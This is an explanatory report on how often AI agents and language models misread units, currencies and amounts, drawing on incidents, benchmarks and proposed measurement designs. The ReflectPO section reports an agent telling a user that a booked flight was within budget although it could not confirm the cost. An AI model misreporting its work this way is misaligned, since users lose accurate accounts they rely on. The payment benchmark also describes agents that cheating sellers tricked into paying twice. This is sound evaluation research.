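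Only the Lobstar Wilde case involves an agent misreading a value while carrying out a task. At Moonwell, an AI model helped write code that people then approved, and conventional software handled everything after that. So there is one fairly well-described public example of an agent making this kind of error, and the main source for it is the agent's developer.

### Why known disasters can't give a rate

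It is tempting to conclude from six cases in 27 years that such errors are rare, or from two AI cases in one month that they are becoming common. Neither follows. Let *N* be the number of authorized actions that systems carry out, *r* the share that have the wrong meaning, and *d* the share of those errors that become publicly known. The number of known cases is then

*K* = *N* × *r* × *d*.

A list of incidents provides only *K*, and very different rates can produce the same list:

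| Actions (*N*) | Error rate (*r*) | Errors | Share that becomes known (*d*) | Known cases (*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 1 million | 6 in 1 million | 6 | 100% | 6 |

Nobody knows *N* for agents, and *d* is probably small and uneven, because large losses are harder to hide. For example, Bithumb's chief executive disclosed at the parliamentary hearing that the exchange had made two earlier mistaken payouts, both very small, and had recovered them. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reported them because lawmakers were already asking about the 620,000 bitcoins.

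Similar misreadings have occurred in medicine. In 1994 Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the Boston Globe, died after a fourfold overdose of a cancer drug. Her doctor had ordered 4 grams per square meter of body surface over four days, and the staff read this as that amount on each of the four days. Her case became one of the best-known medical errors of its time. *Medication Overdose*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that another breast cancer patient received an identical overdose at around the same time and survived.

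The six cases also include no error smaller than fourfold. Confusing US with Canadian dollars changes an amount by less than half, and confusing pounds with kilograms roughly doubles or halves it. Such mistakes may be rare, but more likely people accept the unexpected bill or delivery and never learn the cause. Underpayments may be missing because the seller simply asks for the rest. And when a check catches an error, there is usually no incident to report. If Citigroup's London desk had had the same limit as New York, the trader would have corrected the field and continued working.

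Official counts depend on what each organization chooses to record. Lee reports that South Korea's five largest exchanges listed 57 hacking and system incidents between 2020 and April 2026. Gopax included errors that only prevented users from seeing their balances. Bithumb counted a system failure only if all its users had trouble reaching core services for at least ten minutes, so giving away 620,000 bitcoins would not have counted.

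## How often do language models mishandle units and currencies?

Tests can give an error rate because they have a fixed number of questions with known answers, unlike a list of incidents. In most tests of units and currencies, the model only answers questions and doesn't make payments or change settings. Error rates on plain unit conversions range from about 0.1% to 30%, depending largely on the model, the kind of problem and probably whether the model writes out its working.

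### Centimeters in, meters out

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated short arithmetic problems and restated their quantities in other forms, such as fractions or smaller units. In the unit test, 1,000 problems gave lengths or volumes in a smaller unit, such as centimeters, but asked for the answer in the original unit, such as meters. An answer counted as correct if it exactly equaled the right quantity, in any unit.

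All five systems use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two use the same Qwen model at different levels of compression.

| System | Correct with the original unit | Correct with the smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 98.0% | 69.9% |

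Mistral Small 4 got 301 of the 1,000 problems wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, and the model had to give the total length in meters. It correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimeters, then gave its final answer as 3630 meters instead of 36.3. A schema that required a number and a unit would have accepted this answer.

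The 30% error rate is an average over only four kinds of problem, so it depends on the mix. Mistral's error rate was 2% when it added volumes and 6.5% when it subtracted distances, but 39% when it took a fraction of a tank's capacity and 56% when it multiplied a length, as in the carpenter's problem. Atta-Duncan makes no claim about other kinds of unit conversion and warns that results on generated problems may not carry over to ordinary text.

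Answer length may help explain the gap between the models. Mistral's typical answer to a unit problem was 11 tokens long (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while the Qwen models wrote about 170 to 200 tokens. All of them ran with their reasoning modes off, but the Qwen models had room to work through the conversion in their answers. Atta-Duncan did not test whether this caused the difference. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral wrote much longer answers to problems with fractions and still got 12.6% of them wrong.

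Scoring rules also affect error rates. Atta-Duncan's first scoring program accepted `1.494e4` but not 1.494 × 10⁴, though the prompt never mentioned this requirement. On problems in scientific notation, GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% with that program and 98.8% with a second one that recognized both forms. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how well models answer from documents, marks "500 MB" wrong when the question asks for gigabytes and the expected answer is 0.5 GB. A person would probably accept that answer, but a tool that takes only the number would not.

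*KohakuRAG* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from documents, counts a wrong answer as a unit error if it differs from the right one by roughly a power of ten. One example is an answer of 5,439 liters for the water used to train a language model, when the correct figure was 5,439,000. This rule catches mix-ups between thousands and millions, but it would miss an answer that confused pounds with kilograms or US dollars with Canadian dollars.

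### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

A person comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m would probably convert one of them first. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found evidence that language models often use cruder heuristics instead. They asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which of two lengths or weights was larger, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly repeated the larger quantity.

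Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close, so a single error rate would mean little. To measure closeness, the researchers used a margin based on logarithms:

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two numbers and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2. The margin is therefore about −0.04, and because it is negative, the second length is larger.

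A model comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m could convert both to the same unit. Or it could compare the numbers and the units separately, then weigh the larger number against the larger unit. Both methods give the same answer if the arithmetic is exact. If the model only roughly estimates each difference, the second method works well until the two differences nearly cancel out, as they do here.

To find out which method fits better, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other in thousands of comparisons, then tried to predict that preference from different sets of information. The table shows the share of the variation that each set explained when one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, compared metric lengths. In close comparisons, the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

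| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference, in coarse steps | 84% | 75% |
| Both quantities on a common scale, in coarse steps | 71% | 3% |
| Number difference and unit difference, exact values | 71% | 6% |
| The correct margin | 69% | 2% |

The model made most of its mistakes in close comparisons, where only the coarse separate cues predicted its preference well. The other models and units showed the same general pattern.

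A good prediction doesn't prove that a model uses these cues, so Sasaki and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity. They first trained a method to locate the parts of it that correspond to the number difference and the unit difference. Then, while a model processed one question, they replaced its number difference with the one from a second question and its unit difference with the one from a third. Suppose the new number difference is +1 (the left number is ten times larger) and the new unit difference is −3 (the left unit is a thousand times smaller). The sum is −2, so a model that relies on these cues should choose the quantity on the right.

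The models' answers followed such predictions more often than when the researchers swapped quantities converted to a common scale, at every layer they report for Qwen3-4B-Base. Swapping the converted quantities still worked better than chance, so the models do contain some information about them. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that separate cues explain the behavior better than the alternatives they tested, but they do not rule out exact conversion.

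The finding applies to answers given immediately. A reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, often wrote out a correct conversion. The models were generally less accurate when a comparison mixed metric and imperial units. An agent that must decide at once whether a 0.9 kg parcel is under a 2-pound limit faces the hardest kind of comparison, because the weights are only about 7 grams apart and are given in different systems.

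### Unfamiliar currencies and measures

Models also handle some units better than others. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models 16,576 questions about the GDP per person of 148 countries in 112 currencies. They scored each model as 100 minus its average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. A score of 75 therefore means an average error of 25%, not that a quarter of the answers were wrong.

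| Models | In US dollars | In other currencies | In other currencies, with an explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters or more | 75 | 21 | 75 |
| Smaller | 53 | 12 | 30 |

Asking for an explanation first removed the large models' disadvantage but raised the cost of their answers by about 300%. In their explanations, models usually started with a dollar figure and converted it. Without explanations, the large models did much worse with the currencies of low-income countries than with those of high-income countries. Writing the question in the local language didn't solve the problem. Llama 3.3 scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars even when the question was in Korean.

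To give a country's GDP in Eritrean nakfa, a model must recall the GDP and an exchange rate, then multiply them. An agent that can look up the rate avoids much of this difficulty. But the same study found a similar weakness when the conversion factor never changes. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 scored 57 on prices per kilogram and 29 on prices per pound.

When the question about GDP named no currency, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. US dollars are a sensible choice for international statistics, but they would be the wrong choice for an agent filling in a missing currency code for a shopper in Toronto. The shopper's address might help the agent avoid that mistake.

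Differences in how languages name large numbers can cause scale errors. In *LIT-RAGBench*, models working in Japanese often wrote 760 million yen when the correct amount was 7.6 billion. Japanese has a word for 100 million, *oku*, so 7.6 billion yen is 76 *oku*, and converting between the Japanese and English systems means shifting the decimal point by an unusual number of places. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) also describes models treating figures in different currencies as comparable, but it gives no error rate.

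### Units inside longer problems

A unit conversion is usually one step in a longer task. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave models 940 patient cases and asked them to calculate medical measures, such as a score for kidney function. They counted a unit conversion error when a model put a value into a formula without converting it, used the wrong conversion factor, or converted in the wrong direction. One example is using 134 micromoles per liter as if it were 134 milligrams per deciliter. For creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys, the correct value is about 1.5 milligrams per deciliter, so the error is almost ninetyfold.

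The researchers published detailed error counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with different kinds of help:

| Help given to the model | Unit conversion errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 204 | 426 |
| Running its calculation as Python code | 181 | 91 |
| Looking up the medical formula | 107 | 318 |
| Both code and formula | 83 | 74 |

With reasoning alone, unit errors affected about 22% of cases, assuming no more than one per case. Running code removed most arithmetic errors but few unit errors, because code that leaves out a conversion still runs without an error. The formula helped more, probably because it showed what the calculation required.

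The counts are approximate because another language model assigned the errors to categories. Wang and colleagues compared its judgments with those of medical experts for six types of error, which did not include unit conversion. The categories also overlap. One example given of a wrongly extracted value is reading micromoles per liter as milligrams per deciliter, so some unit errors may be in that category instead.

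A model may also have to continue from someone else's working. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models school mathematics problems with part of the solution already written. In one version they changed the unit partway through without making the working wrong. For example, in a problem that asks for hours, a step that gave 240 minutes became 14,400 seconds. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if its final number differed from the expected one. Each model solved 100 problems with both versions:

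| Model | Correct with the original steps | Correct with the changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Average of all 13 models | 95% | 86% |

GPT-4o-mini gave one answer in seconds when the question specified minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a similar change of unit and returned to the original. The drops for most models are too small to be statistically significant with only 100 problems, and many questions, such as "How long will it take?", never specify a unit. An answer in seconds to such a question could be correct but marked wrong, so the table probably overstates the problem for the stronger models.

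### Stronger and newer models

Much of the evidence of frequent unit errors comes from small or older models. None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026, but some cover earlier models from the same companies. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave agents a financial database, web search and 500 questions about company accounts. The agents called tools but changed nothing. An answer counted as correct if it matched the right value after allowing for scale, so $1.5 billion matched $1,500 million.

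Eight configurations, using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had access to the database and got between 80% and 91% of the answers right. Kim and Huang attributed 501 wrong answers to the agents, but their categories don't separate scale errors from other errors. They put misread currencies in a group of 52 errors that also includes other mistakes, such as giving a quarterly figure instead of a year-to-date total. Misread currencies therefore account for at most 52 of roughly 4,000 answers, or 1.3%.

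Agents asked for the wrong period much more often, which accounted for 213 errors. The database labeled the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while agents assumed it was 2023. The tools' descriptions didn't explain this convention. This is an interpretation error, much like one caused by a missing unit. In the best configuration, confusion about periods caused 29 of 46 errors, and Kim and Huang think better descriptions could prevent most of them. Both work for Daloopa, which runs the database, so they are criticizing their own employer's documentation.

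In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that could run code, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about spreadsheets. The researchers altered the spreadsheets in 12 ways that preserved their meaning, such as converting numbers and their unit labels together, and counted how often a model failed a question it had previously answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with an average failure rate of 9.1% across all 12 kinds of change. The rate for units alone may be lower, because the researchers class unit conversion as one of the simpler changes and found models especially sensitive to changes in how tables relate to each other.

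Other tests removed necessary information or added contradictions, so that no reliable answer existed. A model scored 1 for declining or asking for clarification with a valid reason, 0.5 for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and 0 for simply answering. GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 0.24. None of the tests specifically involved deleting a unit, but a model that answers despite missing data might also guess a missing unit.

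Other studies support the view that stronger models usually fail for reasons other than unit errors. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a small model mishandling an instruction to report amounts in units of 10,000 yuan, while its examples of large-model failures mostly involve reporting periods, accounting definitions and formulas. *PhysElite* (2026) classified 100 wrong answers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to difficult physics problems. Purely numerical errors made up only 6%, and most of the others came from misunderstanding the problem or applying the wrong physical law. The classification had no separate category for unit errors.

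### Adding a converter and a schema

An agent with a converter tool should make fewer of these errors, though the benefit of tools has varied between studies. In *WirelessBench* (2026), a test of engineering problems about wireless networks, 23% of the errors that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made without tools came from confusing units or magnitudes. Agents that used tools almost never confused them. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, however, running code removed only 23 of 204 unit errors.

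To convert a value, an agent must identify the value's unit and the unit the receiving tool expects, then do the arithmetic. A converter handles only the arithmetic. A schema can state the expected unit, but the agent still has to recognize that a conversion is needed. Mistral Small 4 had both units in its context when it turned 3,630 centimeters into 3,630 meters, so a converter would have helped only if the model had used it.

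A converter can also introduce errors if nobody has specified whether it or the model should do the conversion. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs and a separate program converts them. One graph showed the square of the quantity the researchers wanted. Sometimes both the model and the program took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake put the result off by about eight orders of magnitude.

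To fix this, the researchers had the model return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity, and left all conversion to the program. The error for that graph fell to about 10%. Because a model can still convert a value and label it as unconverted, the program also checks whether each value is a plausible size. The same confusion could turn a $50 payment into $5,000 if the agent multiplies by 100 to get cents and the payment tool then does so again.

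The measured rates are more useful for predicting where an agent will make mistakes than how often. A small model that fills in a field without writing out its reasoning is a poor choice for tasks that involve conversions, and unfamiliar currencies deserve extra checks. How often an agent makes such errors also depends on how many of its calls need a conversion. If 5% of calls needed one, GPT-OSS-20B's error rate of 2.9% would cause an error in about 1 call in 700, and Mistral's 30% in about 1 in 70. These figures assume that the agent's conversions are as difficult as Atta-Duncan's problems, that the agent has no tool to help with them and that every value comes with its unit.

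The last assumption is the least realistic, because many tool schemas leave out units, while most of the conversion tests provide them and measure whether the model uses them correctly.

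## How often do agents complete authorized actions with the wrong meaning?

Nobody has published a direct rate. To get one, researchers would have to sample authorized actions by agents in real use, find out what each principal meant and count the actions that did something else. Existing studies mostly test agents on simulated systems. They give a loose upper limit for a few models, show how some of these errors happen and suggest that agents often fail to notice them.

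In *RAILS*, De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) propose a system that checks whether an agent did what it was asked before a payment becomes final. To estimate losses, they needed to know how often agents buy the wrong thing from an honest seller. They write that "no historical base rate exists" for such cases, so they tried rates from 0.5% to 20%. If an AI judge approves most of these bad purchases and each approved one costs $200, the estimated loss per 10,000 payments is about $8,700 at the lowest rate and about $347,000 at the highest.

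Even the low end is a guess based on the rate of card disputes. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan consider that rate conservative because people can dispute a card payment, whereas agents that pay each other may have no such recourse. But they also point out that card disputes concern sellers who didn't deliver or who charged the wrong amount. Those are different events from misread units, which could be much rarer than 0.5%. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's category is also wider than misreading, since it includes an agent that books a hotel for the wrong night.

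### What tests of agents count

Many tests count only the errors that software reports. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, counts a tool call as failed if its output indicates a failure, for example with `"success": false`. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% of calls (GPT-5.4) to 12% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). If an agent paid 50 cents instead of $50 and the software reported success, the call would not count as failed. *LiveClawBench* (2026), which tests agents as personal assistants, searches the output for error keywords and describes the resulting rate as a lower bound that ignores semantic errors.

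Other tests check what the agent did, but they sort the errors into broad categories. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), wrong arguments made up 20.4% of failures, while 70.3% were required actions the agent never took. Wrong arguments made up a larger share of failures in airline tasks (33.9%) and telehealth tasks (25.9%), where the tools had more complicated fields. These percentages are shares of failures, not of calls, and a wrong argument could be a wrong date or a wrong currency.

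Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. Another model labelled the errors in 3,955 runs and found at least one parameter error in 43.3% of them, ranging from 24.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 80.9% for Llama 4 Scout. However, this category includes missing fields and values of the wrong type, which software can reject, and agents sometimes recovered and finished the task. In about half of the runs, the agents also had no documentation for the software. A value in the wrong field would presumably count as a parameter error, but the comparison of models merges 31 detailed types of error into six and gives no separate rate for that mistake.

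The wider literature has the same gap. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One classification it describes has seven types of tool error, and a wrong unit would fall under "incorrect argument values", together with a wrong city or name. The review also cites a study in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. An agent might do the same when a request gives no currency.

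The changed-call rate in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct measure. A call counts as changed if the receiving system executes a different action from the one the call denotes, which is nearly the definition of an interpretation error. The measure leaves out translation errors, because the system executes those calls as written. Some of the test tasks come in pairs, one with a hazard and one without, so a rate from those tasks would depend on how many hazards the researchers included.

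### Agents with a wallet

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave agents small amounts of real money to spend. Each of 12 models attempted 80 payment tasks once. In a typical task, the agent had to buy data from simulated sellers, stay within a budget, answer a financial question and submit an expense report. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed:

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
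| Paid twice for the same thing | 55 |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
| Wrong, untraceable or undelivered data | 12 |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Did not finish | 8 |

No category covers units or currencies. Many of the failures also had little to do with honest misreading, because the researchers had programmed some sellers to cheat. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it already had, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. The 26 tasks built mainly around such tricks produced 107 of the 175 failures.

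Some of the failures in the table could still involve unit errors. In one published task, the agent had to add up the market value of three companies from their share prices and numbers of shares. The data gave the shares in thousands, and the client wanted the answer in millions of dollars. An agent that multiplied price by shares without converting the units would give an answer a thousand times too large. Such a run would probably count as a wrong final answer, the main cause in 25 runs, or 2.6% of the total. More than 25 runs could contain unit errors, because each run has only one main cause, and an agent that paid twice could also have made a unit error. An agent can also pay the right price for data and then miscalculate, so the client gets a wrong number even though the payment is correct.

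### An upper bound of 3.7%

Five models made no payment or budget errors in any of the 80 tasks: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Of these, Fable, Astra and Gemini each passed 79 of the 80 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro made payment or budget errors most often, in 35% of tasks.

A clean record in 80 tasks doesn't mean that a model never makes such errors. Suppose it makes one in a share *p* of tasks, and one task has no influence on the next. The chance of getting through 80 tasks without an error is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

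(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

A model with an error rate above 3.7% would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors, so 3.7% is a 95% upper bound for each of the five models. This bound is weak, since an agent making 10,000 similar purchases a month could make up to 370 errors and still be within it.

The five models all did the same 80 tasks, so pooling their 400 clean runs would lower the bound to about 0.7% without adding evidence about tasks that the benchmark left out. Pooling would also mean choosing the five best records after seeing the results.

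The bound also transfers poorly to other kinds of payment. Every purchase was in USDC, which the researchers counted as exactly one dollar, so no agent could confuse US with Canadian dollars or add two zeros to a price in yen. The amounts were also tiny. In the task about the three companies, the budget was 2.4 cents and most purchases cost a tenth of a cent. Any hundredfold overpayment would have exceeded that budget, so the clean records are some evidence that these models rarely make that mistake in this setting, but not that they rarely make smaller errors in larger purchases.

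Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which developed the benchmark and runs the gateway that all the models used. If that gateway presents prices clearly and consistently, agents will make fewer errors than they would when switching between payment services that use dollars, cents and atomic units. The company has published its results and some examples, but a test on another company's payment software would be more informative.

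### Charging the same fee twice

An action can also take on the wrong meaning because of the actions around it. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in total.

In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and collect a processing fee for each. The correct method was to credit the full amounts and then charge the fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged the fees as well.

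| | Return A | Return B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fee | $8,806.98 | $6,479.31 | $15,286.29 |
| Fee | $137.80 | $206.40 | $344.20 |
| After the fee (correct result) | $8,669.18 | $6,272.91 | $14,942.09 |
| After charging the fee twice | $8,531.38 | $6,066.51 | $14,597.89 |

Grok made this mistake in all eight attempts, Gemini and Sol in seven each, and Opus in five. In 23 of these 27 attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. In the other four, Grok also overlooked an earlier refund of $928.64, so the customer received too much.

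Each action looked reasonable on its own, since the customer was owed a credit and did owe the fees. But an amount doesn't show whether it is before or after fees, just as 5000 doesn't show whether it is in dollars or cents. The agent calculated the credit by one convention and charged the fee by the other. The error was only 2.3% of the correct total, so a limit on payment size wouldn't have caught it.

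Opus also made what looks like a wrong-field error in an equipment-financing task. The bank had authorized instalments of $6,720 and $4,760 to two suppliers. In five of eight attempts, Opus paid the full remaining balances of $19,200 and $13,600, overpaying by $21,320. Lobstar Wilde also gave away a whole balance instead of a smaller amount, though apparently for a different reason.

In another task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, apparently because they left out a $275 debt. One partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little, although the payments still added up to $40,000. Opus and Sol divided the money correctly every time.

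The 27 out of 32 figure comes from one of 50 tasks, so it isn't an error rate for banking work. Repeated attempts at the same task mostly show whether a model repeats its mistake. Dividing by all 1,600 attempts gives 1.7%, but that isn't a useful rate either, because the other tasks had different opportunities for error. Rupawalla keeps the tasks and full logs private so that future models can't train on them, which also makes the counts hard for others to check.

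The results show that strong models can make such errors consistently. Opus and Sol had clean payment records in the *Agent Money Benchmark*, but together they charged the fees twice in 12 of 16 attempts. A low error rate on one kind of payment is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate on another.

### Do agents notice a wrong value?

An error matters less if the agent notices and corrects it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested whether seven models would do this in tasks with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. After a model wrote its first tool call, the test software replaced one value with a wrong one that the schema allowed, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. This imitated an interpretation error that the agent could discover only from the tool's reply.

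Gurram compared each run with a planted error to a run of the same task by the same model without one. Of 516 runs that were correct without the error, 286 (55%) became wrong with it. In some of the other runs, the planted value probably never took effect because the agent's calls failed for another reason. Where every call ran without an error message, 186 of 277 correct runs (67%) became wrong.

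In 157 of the 286 spoiled runs, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The rest failed in other ways. In 39 of them, the agent refused to answer, which is usually better than acting on bad data. According to Gurram, agents rarely notice the wrong reply and repeat the call correctly.

The researcher planted every error, so these results measure how much damage a wrong value does, not how often one occurs. They may also be too pessimistic for current agents, because the models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which were old by late 2026, and the prompt didn't list the tools' parameters. On the other hand, a wrong value can be hard to detect from a tool's output. Manchester's weather looks much like London's, and a payment confirmation that just repeats the wrong amount would be no easier to question.

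### A budget of 20,000 yuan

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) includes the log of an agent that made a currency error no one had planted. In a simulated task, a user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB (Chinese yuan). The tool for setting the limit took US dollars, and the agent's reasoning shows that it had read this.

The agent correctly planned to convert the amount and then set the limit, but it wrote both calls in the same step. The conversion result wasn't available yet, so it entered 20000 as the limit. The limit tool accepted the number and returned `20000.0`. The user now had a limit of $20,000, seven times the intended amount. The conversion tool returned 2857.14 in the same step. The agent then identified that it had entered yuan in a dollar field and reset the limit to 2857.14.

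In this translation error, the agent knew both currencies and had a working converter, so a schema that specified dollars would have added nothing new. Seeing the two numbers together probably helped. If the agent had skipped the conversion, the reply would have contained only the limit it had asked for.

The same log contains a mistake that the agent didn't correct. The user next asked for a business-class flight costing no more than $2,500. The agent booked one, but the booking tool didn't return a price. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it couldn't confirm the cost, but then told the user it was within the allowed range.

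Li and Cai chose this example to illustrate successful recovery, the aim of their training method. Before they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, it later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps on two sets of long tasks. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Another model judged which steps were wrong. The figures cover errors of every kind, so the correction rate for currency errors could be quite different.

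### How to measure the rate directly

To study this directly, researchers would start with the logs of agents in real use and draw a random sample of calls that change something and contain a quantity, a currency, a code or an identifier. They would have to choose the calls before knowing their outcomes, because a sample of complaints or error messages would leave out silent failures. They should also keep the other calls from each task to catch errors such as the double fee, which shows up only when someone reads the credit and the charge together.

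Recording what the principal meant is harder. Principals could fill in a short form, which the agent never sees, giving the amount, unit, currency and recipient. This would be better than showing them the agent's call and asking whether it was right, because many would probably just agree, and some would notice an error that would otherwise have gone through. Filling in the form might make principals word their requests more carefully, which would lower the error rate. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign half of them to complete the form before making the request and the other half to complete it immediately afterwards, before they see any result.

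Records of intent can be wrong even in a laboratory. Gurram audited 945 test tasks and found that the stored list of correct calls contradicted the request in 360 of them, often because the software that generated the tasks had picked a product or date twice and got different results. Gurram had to work out the correct calls again from the requests.

For each sampled call, the researchers would then compare the form, the signed call and the change in the receiving system. Pysklo and colleagues already do something similar for the last of these. They copy the database before and after a run, and the run fails if anything changed that the task doesn't explain. Suppose the form gives $50 and the tool's documentation specifies cents:

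| Signed amount | Change in the receiving system | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 | $50 paid | Correct |
| 50 | $0.50 paid | Translation error |
| 5000 | $5,000 paid | Interpretation error |
| 50 | $50 paid | Two errors that cancel out |

The last row wouldn't count towards the rate, because the principal got the right result. It is still worth recording, because if somebody fixed only one of the two errors, the next payment would be wrong.

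A program could convert the amounts to the same unit and flag any mismatch. People would then label each mismatch as an error of unit, scale, currency, field, code or identifier, and ask the principal about doubtful cases. A language model shouldn't do this checking alone. In Gurram's experiment, checking the agents' calls and answers against the correct tool results showed that the planted errors raised the failure rate by 22 percentage points. The increase measured by a panel of three language models, which saw only a description of each task, was 2.5 points.

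Researchers also can't ethically let a $5,000 payment go through when they know the principal meant $50. They could first compare the form with the signed call, hold back any mismatch and run it on a copy of the receiving system instead. This would work for translation errors, but an interpretation error may not be visible until the real system acts, so the first calls to any new tool should be small or reversible.

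### How many calls?

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The chance of finding at least one error in *n* independent calls is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

That is about 37 times the number of payment tasks that each model attempted in the *Agent Money Benchmark*. If the researchers found no errors in 2,995 calls, they could put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate. Estimating the rate takes many more calls than detecting it:

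| Goal, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Calls needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one error | 2,995 |
| 99% chance of finding at least one error | 4,603 |
| Estimate the rate to within 50% | About 15,400 |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | About 96,000 |

The last two rows use the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval. All four rows assume that every call is labelled correctly. If the labelling missed a fifth of the errors, the first figure would rise to 3,744. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the researchers wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 correct calls, about half of the errors they reported wouldn't be real, so they would need to confirm every reported error with the principal.

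The calls also have to be independent, and calls to the same tool often aren't. If a field's description is misleading, many agents may misread it the same way. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of calls per tool and *ρ* measures how alike those calls are. With 20 calls per tool and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, which raises the required sample from 2,995 calls to about 8,700. Taking one call from each of 2,995 tools would avoid the increase, but few companies use that many tools, so several would have to share their logs.

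Researchers could save effort by concentrating on risky calls. Suppose 5% of calls need a conversion and all the errors occur in those calls. An overall error rate of 1 in 1,000 then means that 1 in 50 conversions goes wrong, so checking 149 conversions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The researchers would still need to sample the other calls, because *Bank-World*'s double fee involved no conversion.

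## Can dimensional type checking catch these errors?

Dimensional type checking, which dates from the 1970s, can catch some of these misreadings. Programmers label each number with a unit, and software checks that the units are compatible. The method is good at finding conflicts between labels, but it can't check a number that has no unit, such as a 50 in a tool call. Most of the documented incidents began with an unlabeled number.

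### Units as lists of exponents

Most programming languages treat 3 meters and 3 feet as the number 3, so a program can add them and get 6. A dimensional checker also keeps track of the unit, as a list of exponents. With the kilogram, meter and second as base units, a newton (kg·m/s²) is (1, 1, −2), a meter is (0, 1, 0) and a plain number is (0, 0, 0). A few rules then give the unit of any calculation:

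| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Add the exponents | Newtons × seconds: (1, 1, −2) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, −1) |
| Divide | Subtract the exponents | Meters ÷ seconds: (0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1) |
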